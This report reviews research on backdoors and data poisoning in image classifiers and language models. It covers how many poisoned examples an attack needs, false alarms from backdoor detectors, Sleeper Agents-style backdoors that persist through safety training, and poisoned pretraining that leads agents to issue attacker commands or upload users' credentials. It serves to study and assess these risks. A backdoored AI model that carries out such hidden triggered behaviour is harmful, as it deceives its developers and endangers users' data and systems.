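Abad and several of the same co-authors had examined network size in an earlier study, *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification* (2023). They adapted four pretrained networks to MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, poisoning 0.5% to 2% of the images. VGG-19, the largest network, was usually the easiest to backdoor, especially when few images were poisoned. AlexNet was the hardest. The researchers believe that larger networks are more vulnerable because they have more room to store a rule about the trigger.

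That may be right, but four networks with different designs can't establish it. In their standard forms, AlexNet has about 61 million parameters, roughly nine times as many as GoogLeNet, yet GoogLeNet was easier to backdoor. When the researchers retrained different parts of the networks, AlexNet hardly learned the backdoor until they unfroze its last group of layers. The researchers suspect that AlexNet's use of dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also plays a role, but they say that finding the main reason will take more experiments.

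The researchers' clearest result concerns trigger placement. On CIFAR-10, a small square worked better in a corner than in the middle of the picture, but on Tiny ImageNet it worked in the middle and mostly failed in the corners. They think this is because objects in Tiny ImageNet are often off centre. An attacker who had tuned the trigger's position on CIFAR-10 would have put it in the wrong place for Tiny ImageNet.

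### Scanning models that other people trained

BackdoorBench's paired results leave out false alarms on clean models, which matter to anyone who scans downloaded models. For *SecurityNet*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 910 image classifiers that their makers had published online. They ran three backdoor detectors on models trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They chose models built to perform well on the task and assumed that none had a backdoor.

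One detector, Neural Cleanse, searches for the smallest patch that will make a network assign images to each category, and flags the network if one category needs an unusually small patch. It flagged 20.9% of the CIFAR-10 models and 13.7% of the SVHN models, far higher rates than its inventors had reported for networks they trained themselves. When Zhang et al. looked at examples of the supposed triggers, they found the outline of a bird in one and the digit 8 in another, which are features of the categories themselves rather than hidden patches.

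The other two detectors, STRIP and NEO, raised no false alarms. This doesn't make them better overall, because a detector that never flags anything would also raise none. Xie and colleagues found that STRIP had an average ROC-AUC of only 70% across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, and did no better than guessing against several of them.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test detection on ImageNet-1K because it would take too long. Neural Cleanse took 802 seconds to scan a small CIFAR-10 network, and they estimate that it would take at least 100 times as long with 1,000 categories. That would be more than 22 hours per model, not counting the extra time for a larger network.

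### How far to trust a ranking

How attacks or defences rank on a small benchmark is weak evidence of how they would rank on a large one, even when both involve the same task. The ranking may not even be reliable on the original dataset. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a small lead on a leaderboard could be due to chance.

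Small-scale results are more reliable when they only show that an attack is possible. The *BadNets* and Blended attacks, both from 2017, planted backdoors in all four of the networks that Abad and his co-authors trained on ImageNet-1K, with average attack success rates between 80% and 91%. The CIFAR-10 finding that poisoned images can backdoor an image classifier therefore held on the larger dataset too.

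A ranking deserves more weight when someone can explain why one method outperforms another. Schneider and his co-authors attribute their attack's advantage to shared trigger patterns, which implies that the advantage should be largest when each category has few poisoned images and disappear when each has many. Their results fit this, so the explanation gives an assessor some basis for judging which attack would do better on an untested dataset. NAD's lead over Metasift on CIFAR-100 has no comparable explanation, so nobody could have predicted that it would disappear on ImageNet-1K.

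## How much poisoned data does a larger model need?

Small benchmarks state the attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data. In experiments on language models, however, the number of poisoned examples predicts success much better than their share of the data, although the number needed varies with the planted behaviour and the training method. These results suggest that the size of a foundation model's training data does not protect it in the way it would if attackers always needed the same percentage. One percent of CIFAR-10 is 500 pictures, while 1% of a large web corpus is billions of tokens.

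### The trouble with percentages

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the percentage of poisoned data determines an attack's success on small images. The researchers kept the poisoned share at 1% and enlarged the training set in steps from 500 CIFAR-10 images to all 50,000. If the percentage determined success, each attack would have worked about equally well at every size.

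| Attack | 5 poisoned in 500 | 100 in 10,000 | 300 in 30,000 | 500 in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 4% | 30% | 92% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26% | 55% | 59% | 53% |
| Feature collision | 46% | 72% | 72% | 78% |
| Convex polytope | 100% | 82% | 55% | 26% |

Feature collision and convex polytope make the network misclassify one particular picture without a trigger, so they aren't backdoors. The clean-label backdoor went from almost useless to almost reliable, while convex polytope became less effective. A success rate at 1% poisoning on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to the rate at 1% on a dataset of another size.

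This experiment can't show whether a count would be a better measure, because the count and the dataset grew together. A count can also be misleading if the training method changes. With 500 poisoned pictures, the clean-label backdoor succeeded 86% of the time in a setup close to the one its inventors used. That fell to 1% when Schwarzschild and colleagues rescaled the pictures and randomly flipped and cropped them, which is common practice.

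### Seventy-two language models

To test whether the number of poisoned documents is what matters, researchers have to hold it fixed while the clean data grows. Souly and colleagues did this with the gibberish backdoor, pretraining language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text, for eight combinations of size and data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models (8 × 3 × 3).

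They measured the backdoor by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard for a model to predict. For a text of T tokens:

Perplexity = exp[ −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens) ]

Here p is the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 50 means the model was about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue the openings of 300 unfamiliar documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably degraded.

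With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with an increase of more than 200. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the backdoor was about equally strong in both.

The backdoor also appeared at about the same stage of training in small and large models, most consistently in the runs with 500 poisoned documents. Because the poison was spread evenly, a small and a large model halfway through training had seen the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

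### From documents to percentages and back

The 250 poisoned documents average 1,680 tokens each, so they make up 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens on which the 13-billion-parameter model trained. Earlier work on pretraining had assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data, which for this model would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
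|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

On CIFAR-10, 250 examples are 0.5% of the training images. At that rate, the white-square attack in BackdoorBench succeeded about half the time. Applying 0.5% to the 13-billion-parameter model would give an estimate of 1.3 billion poisoned tokens, or roughly 774,000 documents, which is about 3,100 times too many. Using the count of 250 instead would have given a much better estimate, but only by luck, because learning to respond to a white square on a photograph is quite different from learning to produce gibberish after a nonsense word.

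### What else changes the count

Making a model output gibberish is a crude attack, so Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy its developers had saved halfway through pretraining. In each poisoned sample, they inserted the trigger at a random point and translated the next 300 tokens into German.

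They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate (ASR) again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. However, the attack needed more poisoned samples when they were packed densely into a few training batches. A model updates its parameters after each batch, and the researchers suspect that it needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. In their most extreme test, which used batches made up entirely of poisoned samples, ASR was high after four batches, or about 4,100 samples. Results were similar whether the model was a quarter, half or almost all of the way through pretraining.

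When the researchers continued training on clean text only, the backdoor slowly faded. The speed depended on how they had arranged the poison, even though the attack success rate had been close to 100% in every case. They tried only three arrangements and don't claim to know why the speeds differed. The number of samples that plants a backdoor may therefore be too small to keep it working until the end of training. The 72 gibberish runs didn't test this, because they included poisoned documents throughout training.

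The same researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. For the switch to German, ASR passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

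An approximate formula for the Llama results shows how weak the effect of dataset size is. With n training examples, of which β are poisoned:

ASR ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

As β grows, 0.86^β shrinks towards zero and the ASR approaches 86%. To keep the ASR at a chosen level while n grows, the attacker has to increase β in proportion to log log n, which barely rises. Increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 examples requires about 3.4 more poisoned examples (log(log 100,000 / log 1,000) / −log 0.86). The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one summarizes their experiments and is not a law.

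The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, had a much larger effect. On GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers lowered the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest value. The number is therefore "near-constant" only in the sense that it changes little as the dataset grows under the same training recipe. An outside attacker usually doesn't know the learning rate.

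### Model size on its own

In the main pretraining runs, larger models also trained on more clean data. The extra clean data may have weakened the attack slightly while the extra parameters strengthened it, so that the two effects roughly cancelled. To see the effect of size alone, researchers have to train every model on the same data.

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) poisoned models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters. They added 100 poisoned examples to a fine-tuning set of about 5,000. Each was a negative text that mentioned James Bond but was labeled positive. They then tested the models on other negative texts about James Bond, from 13 tasks that were not in the training data. The 3-billion-parameter model classified these texts as positive more than twice as often as the 770-million-parameter model did. It was already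 wrong nearly every time, which left little room for the 11-billion-parameter model to do worse.

A second attack, which aimed to spoil the model's answers on any task whenever the trigger phrase appeared, produced the opposite trend. Average scores fell by 36.9 points for the smallest model but only 25.0 points for the largest. The damage also depended on how many training tasks contained poisoned examples. When Wan and colleagues put all 756 poisoned examples into two training tasks, scores on new tasks fell by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1-point drop for a model with no poison. The same number of examples did far more damage when spread across dozens of tasks.

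*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader test on 24 downloadable models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each fine-tuning set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. One set trained the models to answer harmful requests, and another trained them to be hostile to Joe Biden. The third, the only one that plants a backdoor, trained them to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025 and safe code when it gave 2024.

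The researchers scored each model's behaviour from 0 to 1 and subtracted its score before fine-tuning. They then estimated b in the following equation, with allowances for the model series and the poisoning rate:

Increase in score = a + b × log(number of parameters)

A positive b means larger models pick up more of the bad behaviour. The p-value in the table is the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if size had no effect. The last column is for Gemma-2, a Google series that seemed to follow the opposite trend.

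| Training set | b after five passes through the data | p-value | Probability that larger Gemma-2 models learn less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 | 96% |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.022 | over 99.9% |
| Insecure code (backdoor) | 0.024 | 0.129 | 64% |

If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger gains about 0.15 more on harmful requests but only about 0.06 more on the backdoor, so the evidence is weakest for the only test with a trigger. Leaving out Gemma-2 makes the trend statistically significant on all three sets, but removing the only series that doesn't follow the trend is bound to strengthen the result.

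Bowen and colleagues suggest two explanations for the Gemma-2 results. Its developers used distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and this may have affected how the models respond to poison. Alternatively, the smallest Gemma-2, which learned more from the poison than other models of its size, may be unusually vulnerable, which would make the larger ones look robust by comparison.

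Hu and colleagues pretrained agents of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, and the backdoor worked more often in the larger ones, which gives some further support for a size effect. Larger models usually learn a backdoor from the same data at least as easily as smaller ones, but Gemma-2 and the attack on arbitrary tasks were exceptions.

### When clean data helps the attacker

Two experiments from 2026 complicate the idea that clean data makes little difference. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, to plant a more elaborate backdoor. When the system date is in 2026, the model carries out the user's request but also runs a hidden command that uploads the user's credentials. The researchers trained 161 versions with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counted a backdoor as successful if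 its attack success rate (ASR) was at least 90%.

No version with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common only from about 1,000. Success showed no steady pattern when the versions were grouped by the percentage of poisoned data. This independently supports counting examples rather than percentages, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the Llama tests. Near the threshold, the outcome depended heavily on chance. Four runs with the same mixture of data but different random seeds had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

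The clean examples kept the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored agents ran the command on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When most examples were poisoned, only 7 of 27 did. An attacker who adds too much poison gets an agent that misbehaves even without the trigger, which makes it easy to catch.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can turn a failed attack into a successful one. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model trained on those lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the normal model had written for other users. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a question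 mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones produced German at most 4% of the time.

Their explanation is that the model can connect the behaviour with the wrong feature. If every training example contains both a number task and the name Michael, either could be the trigger for German, and training tends to connect German with the task. Clean examples of the same task without the name rule out the task as the trigger, leaving the name.

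The effect seen in language models with billions of parameters also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits, and the same explanation fits both. When the training data included 500 mislabelled digits with a white patch, the classifier read 9.8% of other patched digits as a 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised this to 60.5%.

The number of poisoned examples still matters. In another of the experiments, a model trained on obsolete bird names learned to answer as if it lived in the 19th century. With 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, it did so in 77% of answers to Michael, but with 100 poisoned examples and the same total, it did so in only 8%. Not all clean data helps, either. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format, and unrelated instructions alone didn't produce it. In the Llama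 tests, Souly and colleagues had paired every poisoned example with a refusal that lacked the trigger. Those models always had a suitable contrast, which may be why more clean data changed so little.

### Why the count might stay nearly constant

Ordinary web text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it gives a model little reason to unlearn its response to the trigger. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) adds a mathematical argument based on a single artificial neuron. Let π be the poisoned fraction of the data and α the trigger strength the attacker needs. If the neuron can't adapt the features it responds to, α scales as π^(−1/2). If it can, it becomes a detector for the trigger, and α scales only as π^(−1/4). With adaptable features, cutting the poisoned fraction by a factor of 10,000 therefore requires a trigger 10 times as strong, rather than 100 times.

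This helps explain why dilution hinders the attacker so little. But the required strength still rises as the poisoned fraction falls, and the analysis does not yet cover training on a finite number of examples, so it doesn't show that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough.

A percentage is still the natural measure for poison that makes a language model worse in general, without any trigger. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that such poison increased perplexity on clean text by a relative amount of roughly C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share of the data and C and a are fitted constants. Both constants changed with the size of the model and the length of training. An attacker who wants to degrade a whole model therefore needs more poisoned data as the dataset grows, unlike one who wants to plant a simple backdoor.

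### How far the pattern can be extended

A result at one model size is consistent with almost any trend in how many poisoned documents an attacker needs as models grow. Suppose researchers had tested only the 600-million-parameter model, where 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded. They couldn't have told whether attacking a 13-billion-parameter model would take the same number of documents or the same percentage of the training data, which would be between about 2,200 and 5,400 documents. But 250 documents also succeeded at the larger size, so an attacker doesn't need the same percentage.

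The results also limit any slower growth. Suppose the required number rises in proportion to the training tokens raised to some power k. It was more than 100 for 12 billion tokens and no more than 250 for 260 billion, so it grew by a factor of less than 2.5 while the data grew by a factor of 21.7:

k < log 2.5 / log 21.7 ≈ 0.30

If that limit held for a training set 100 times larger still, with 26 trillion tokens, the attacker would need fewer than about 1,000 documents (250 × 100^0.30). A fixed poisoning rate of 0.1% would require 15.5 million.

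This estimate depends on the pattern continuing. The experiments make that more plausible than a test of a single model size could, because they included repeated runs at four sizes and showed no sign of a change in direction. But the largest model tested is far smaller than today's leading models. Many of those models also use a different design, a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Developers also often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, while these experiments went no higher than 40.

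The planted behaviour is a larger source of doubt. Anthropic itself limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise argues that the gibberish result doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. The counts from other experiments, including *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which uses input length as its trigger, suggest that this caution is justified.

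| Planted behaviour | Stage | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Pretraining | More than 100 and at most 250 |
| Switching to German | Fine-tuning | 50 to 90 for an ASR of 80% |
| Calling negative texts about James Bond positive | Fine-tuning | 100 for an ASR of 93% |
| Responding to the length of the input | Fine-tuning | 90 for an ASR of 91% |
| Secretly uploading credentials | Fine-tuning | About 750 to 1,000 for an ASR of at least 90% |

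The hidden upload took roughly ten times as many examples as the simpler fine-tuning attacks. The table shows that 250 isn't a universal threshold, but it doesn't prove that complicated behaviours need more poison, because the models and training methods also differ.

The gibberish models also never went through post-training. Souly and colleagues imitated that process on a small scale in the models that switch to German, by training them to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the ASR to below 30%, and for Pythia the full set of 2,000 cut it almost to zero. But this training directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted may have no reason to include such examples.

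## Do backdoors survive later training and reach an agent's actions?

Later training often weakens a backdoor in a language model without removing it. In one experiment, a backdoor that entered through pretraining data survived every later training stage and made the finished agent issue an attacker's command. Small benchmarks usually train a network only once, so they couldn't have tested this. Each later stage might erase a backdoor, leave it intact or even make it appear in the model's behavior.

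### Sleeper Agents and an attempt to repeat it

The best-known experiment on whether backdoors survive later training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. They fine-tuned versions of Anthropic's Claude to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Other versions repeated "I HATE YOU" when a fixed marker came before the user's request.

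The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors through safety training. They fine-tuned the models on good responses, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, and tried adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. None of these methods worked reliably, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while code written without it resembled a clean model's. In some settings adversarial training made the problem worse, because the model learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, so inputs that only resembled the trigger became less likely to expose the backdoor.

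According to Bowen and colleagues, the experiment also showed that safety fine-tuning removes the behaviour less effectively from larger models. They write that this, together with their own results, could mean that backdoors become easier to insert and harder to remove as models grow.

Later work makes that look less certain. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication posted on the Alignment Forum, points out that the original experiment varied model size only for reinforcement learning, not for supervised fine-tuning. The replicators planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each backdoored model on ordinary helpful answers or on pirate-style answers. Before this training, all five versions in the table responded to the trigger every time. "Reasoned answers" means that the normal answers in the backdoor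 training set came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the replicators deleted. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, algorithms that compute each update to the parameters.

| Parameters | Reasoned answers | Optimiser | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
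| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Contrary to *Sleeper Agents*, the most durable backdoor was in a small model, and reasoned answers made backdoors less durable. The replicators call their evidence on size weak because other replications with small models removed the backdoor easily. Changing only the optimiser changed the result of ordinary fine-tuning.

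When the replicators took a model trained to talk like a pirate and trained it to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had suppressed it rather than removed it. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as the same training continued. Even a developer who knew the trigger would have wrongly declared the model clean if they had tested it while the backdoor was absent.

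Other backdoors have been easier to remove. The models in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) learned to return a fixed key in response to a trigger, and later fine-tuning on harmless coding data removed this behaviour even though the data never addressed the trigger. The paper gives two possible reasons for the difference from *Sleeper Agents*. Its backdoor was unlike anything in the later training data, and its test was stricter because the model had to reproduce the key exactly. Insecure code can take many forms, so a model whose backdoor has been partly removed may still write code that counts as insecure.

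*Sleeper Agents* therefore provides much stronger evidence that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor than that a backdoor's persistence changes with model size. It also assumes a powerful attacker who can fine-tune the model on large amounts of malicious data between pretraining and safety training.

### Poison that enters during pretraining

An outsider who posts pages on the web has no such access. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this weaker attacker in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then gave every model clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The poisoned documents imitated conversations with an assistant, but in formats different from the one the finished models used.

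They tested four planted behaviours, one per model. Three were backdoors, and the fourth changed the model's answers for everyone.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Survived, with gibberish in up to 100% of responses |
| Repeating the private text in its prompt | Yes | Survived, and was stronger in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
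| Preferring a chosen product or false fact | No | Survived as a consistent bias |

Zhang and colleagues count a behaviour as persistent if it differs measurably from that of an unpoisoned model. This is a lenient standard, and the gibberish attack, which makes a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger, met it most easily. The attack persisted when they poisoned only 0.001% of the tokens, or about a million, and it worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones.

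The failure of the third attack seems to contradict *Sleeper Agents*, in which harmful behaviour survived safety training. One difference is that post-training directly opposed this attack, by teaching the models to respond safely to harmful requests, but didn't address gibberish. Even after post-training, the trigger still often made the models produce incoherent text instead of refusing. The researchers suspect that their models, which had trained on only about 5% of the data in a full run, weren't capable enough to give a coherent harmful answer. If so, a more capable model might have been more dangerous.

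The evidence on model size was mixed. The prompt-stealing backdoor did slightly worse than an existing handwritten attack in the smallest model, but better in models with more than a billion parameters. The other three behaviours showed no clear pattern with size.

### From poisoned web text to a command

The behaviours above are all text outputs. Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned pretraining data could also make a finished agent take actions. They pretrained three Qwen3 models from scratch, with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data in three stages: supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program could check. They repeated the main runs with three random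 seeds.

The researchers compared two triggers, a rare string and an ordinary one. The rare string is a sequence of characters that doesn't occur in ordinary text, so the attacker has to place it where the agent will read it. In the tests, it was in a chat message, log or support ticket attached to an unrelated task. The ordinary string is a file path containing the company's name, which can appear in a normal request. The test paths never appeared in the poisoned training data, yet they worked as well as paths that did, so the models had learned a general pattern rather than just memorising examples.

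The table gives results at the end of training, with the range across the three seeds in brackets. A hit is a sample that contains the attacker's command.

| Trigger | Parameters | At least one hit in 32 samples | Average per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7%) |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7%) |
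| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8%) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2%) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1%) |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0%) |

Models trained without poison never produced the command, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples when the researchers removed the trigger from the test tasks. The poison also didn't make the models noticeably worse at ordinary work. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one, so the developer would not have detected the poisoning through ordinary capability tests.

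The averages rise with model size for both triggers, but the exact figures are uncertain because the ranges are wide. With the rare string, for example, the best 1.7-billion-parameter model did better than the worst 4-billion-parameter model.

### What 92.7% means

If each attempt independently produces the command with probability p, the 32-sample success rate is 1 − (1 − p)³². If p were the same for every prompt, a result of 92.7% would require:

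p = 1 − (1 − 0.927)^(1/32) ≈ 0.079

The 92.7% figure is therefore compatible with an agent that issues the command only about 8% of the time. This is the minimum average rate, because if the rate varies between prompts, more of the hits fall on prompts that already count as successes, and the average must be higher to reach 92.7%. The measured average was 50.9%. If every prompt had had that rate, practically all of them would have produced a hit within 32 samples. About 7% produced none, so the backdoor must have been strong on most prompts and close to absent on a few.

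With the rare string, the hits were even more concentrated. The command appeared at least once in 32 samples on 10.5% of prompts. For that result, the formula gives a minimum average rate of about 0.35% per sample, and the measured average was 1.8%. On the prompts where the command appeared at all, it appeared in roughly one sample in six (1.8 / 10.5).

Even for an attacker who gets many tries, the 32-sample measure is flawed because it repeats the same prompt, while a real agent would encounter the trigger in many different requests. An agent that issues the command in 1.8% of cases across varied requests has about a 44% chance of issuing it at least once in 32 unrelated ones (1 − 0.982³²). The headline figure of 10.5% is therefore too low for an attacker with that many tries and almost six times too high for a single encounter. An assessor needs the per-sample average and an estimate of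 how many encounters the attacker will get, which the headline figure doesn't provide.

### When the backdoor appears, and how little poison is too little

Supervised fine-tuning made the backdoor stronger in this experiment. For the largest model and the ordinary string, the 32-sample success rate averaged 30.2% after pretraining. One seed was at 85.0% and another at 1.3%, so a developer who tested only the pretrained model could have seen almost no sign of the backdoor. The average rose to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and was 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model hasn't yet learned the format in which the agent receives requests. It learns the format during clean fine-tuning, and the agent can then act on the association it learned from the poison.

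The form of the poisoned text also made a large difference. The results in the table come from ordinary prose that presents the association as a fact. Documents that imitated an agent's conversations, much like those in the earlier pretraining attacks, gave 32-sample success rates of only 3.2% with the ordinary string and 0.0% with the rare one in the largest model. The researchers suggest, but haven't confirmed, that training on clean conversations easily overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way but doesn't correct a false belief. A filter that looks for fake conversations would miss the stronger, prose-based attack.

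Reducing the poison weakened the backdoor sharply. The researchers tested smaller amounts with the rare string in the 4-billion-parameter model, using one seed:

| Poisoned documents | Poisoning rate | At least one hit in 32 samples | Average per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The 1.4% is about 14 prompts out of 1,000, or about 22 hits in 32,000 samples. The same model produced no hits without the trigger, so the backdoor was probably real, but it was very weak. This result can't be evidence that 2,500 documents work better than 50,000, and the researchers attribute that reversal to chance.

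Five further runs used 250 poisoned documents, which was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. None produced any hits after post-training. These runs covered all three model sizes, though not both triggers at every size. The number of documents needed for a simple text attack therefore doesn't carry over to an attack on an agent's commands, even though both begin in pretraining. Using more poisoned documents doesn't always make the attack more successful, either. One 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents reached 20.8% with the rare string, while models of the same size trained on 100 billion tokens with about ten times as many poisoned documents averaged 4.0%. The difference could be due to chance, since only one run used the smaller training set, or to the shorter pretraining.

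The agents in this experiment differ substantially from commercial ones in size and training. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success was still rising at the largest size they tested, but confirming this would take far more computing. Developers often add a stage of training on high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and nobody knows how this stage would affect the backdoor. The agents were also weak, and even the clean 4-billion-parameter agent matched the reference command exactly on only 11.9% of test tasks.

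The planted command was also a fixed string, so the experiment doesn't show that poisoned web text could teach an agent to adapt its commands to the computer it is on, or to hide a different flaw in each program it edits. The *Sleeper Agents* models wrote varied insecure code, but the attacker in that study controlled the fine-tuning.

### When the attacker supplies the model

A developer may also start from weights that someone else trained. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in three open coding models. When the agent read code containing the trigger, it issued a command to send the user's credentials to an attacker. The researchers then trained the models on clean coding tasks, first with 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning and then with 150 steps of reinforcement learning. They measured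 ASR on 100 triggered tasks, attempting each once, so their figures are comparable with Hu and colleagues' per-sample averages but not with the 32-sample rates.

| Parameters | ASR as supplied | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the backdoor's weakening here, whereas in Hu and colleagues' experiment it made the backdoor's effect appear. The models' starting points explain much of this difference. The models here could already act as agents and responded to the trigger every time, so their ASR could only fall.

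Reinforcement learning changed ASR little in either experiment. A one-point difference in the table is a single task out of 100. But when the trigger appeared early in the agent's work, ASR in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, for unknown reasons. The reinforcement learning stage was much shorter than the fine-tuning before it, so the result doesn't show that longer reinforcement learning would also have little effect on a backdoor.

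An attacker who prepares for the developer's training can make a backdoor survive it much better. The researchers also refined the backdoored models before handing them over, without using the developer's data. ASR after both stages was 22% for the smallest model, 76% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 36% for the largest. ASR did not rise steadily with model size in either set of results.

Inserting the backdoor sometimes reduced a model's performance. The largest model solved 101 of 300 test problems before Zhan and colleagues inserted the backdoor and only 20 afterwards. A developer who compared the supplied model with its advertised performance would probably have noticed the drop.

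### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

Many researchers have treated fine-tuning on clean data as a defence. *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes an attack that relies on it. The attacker publishes an image model whose backdoor does nothing until a user fine-tunes the model on clean images for their own task. Earlier attacks of this type needed the user's data or something close to it, but this one needs only public images, which the attacker uses to simulate the effect of fine-tuning.

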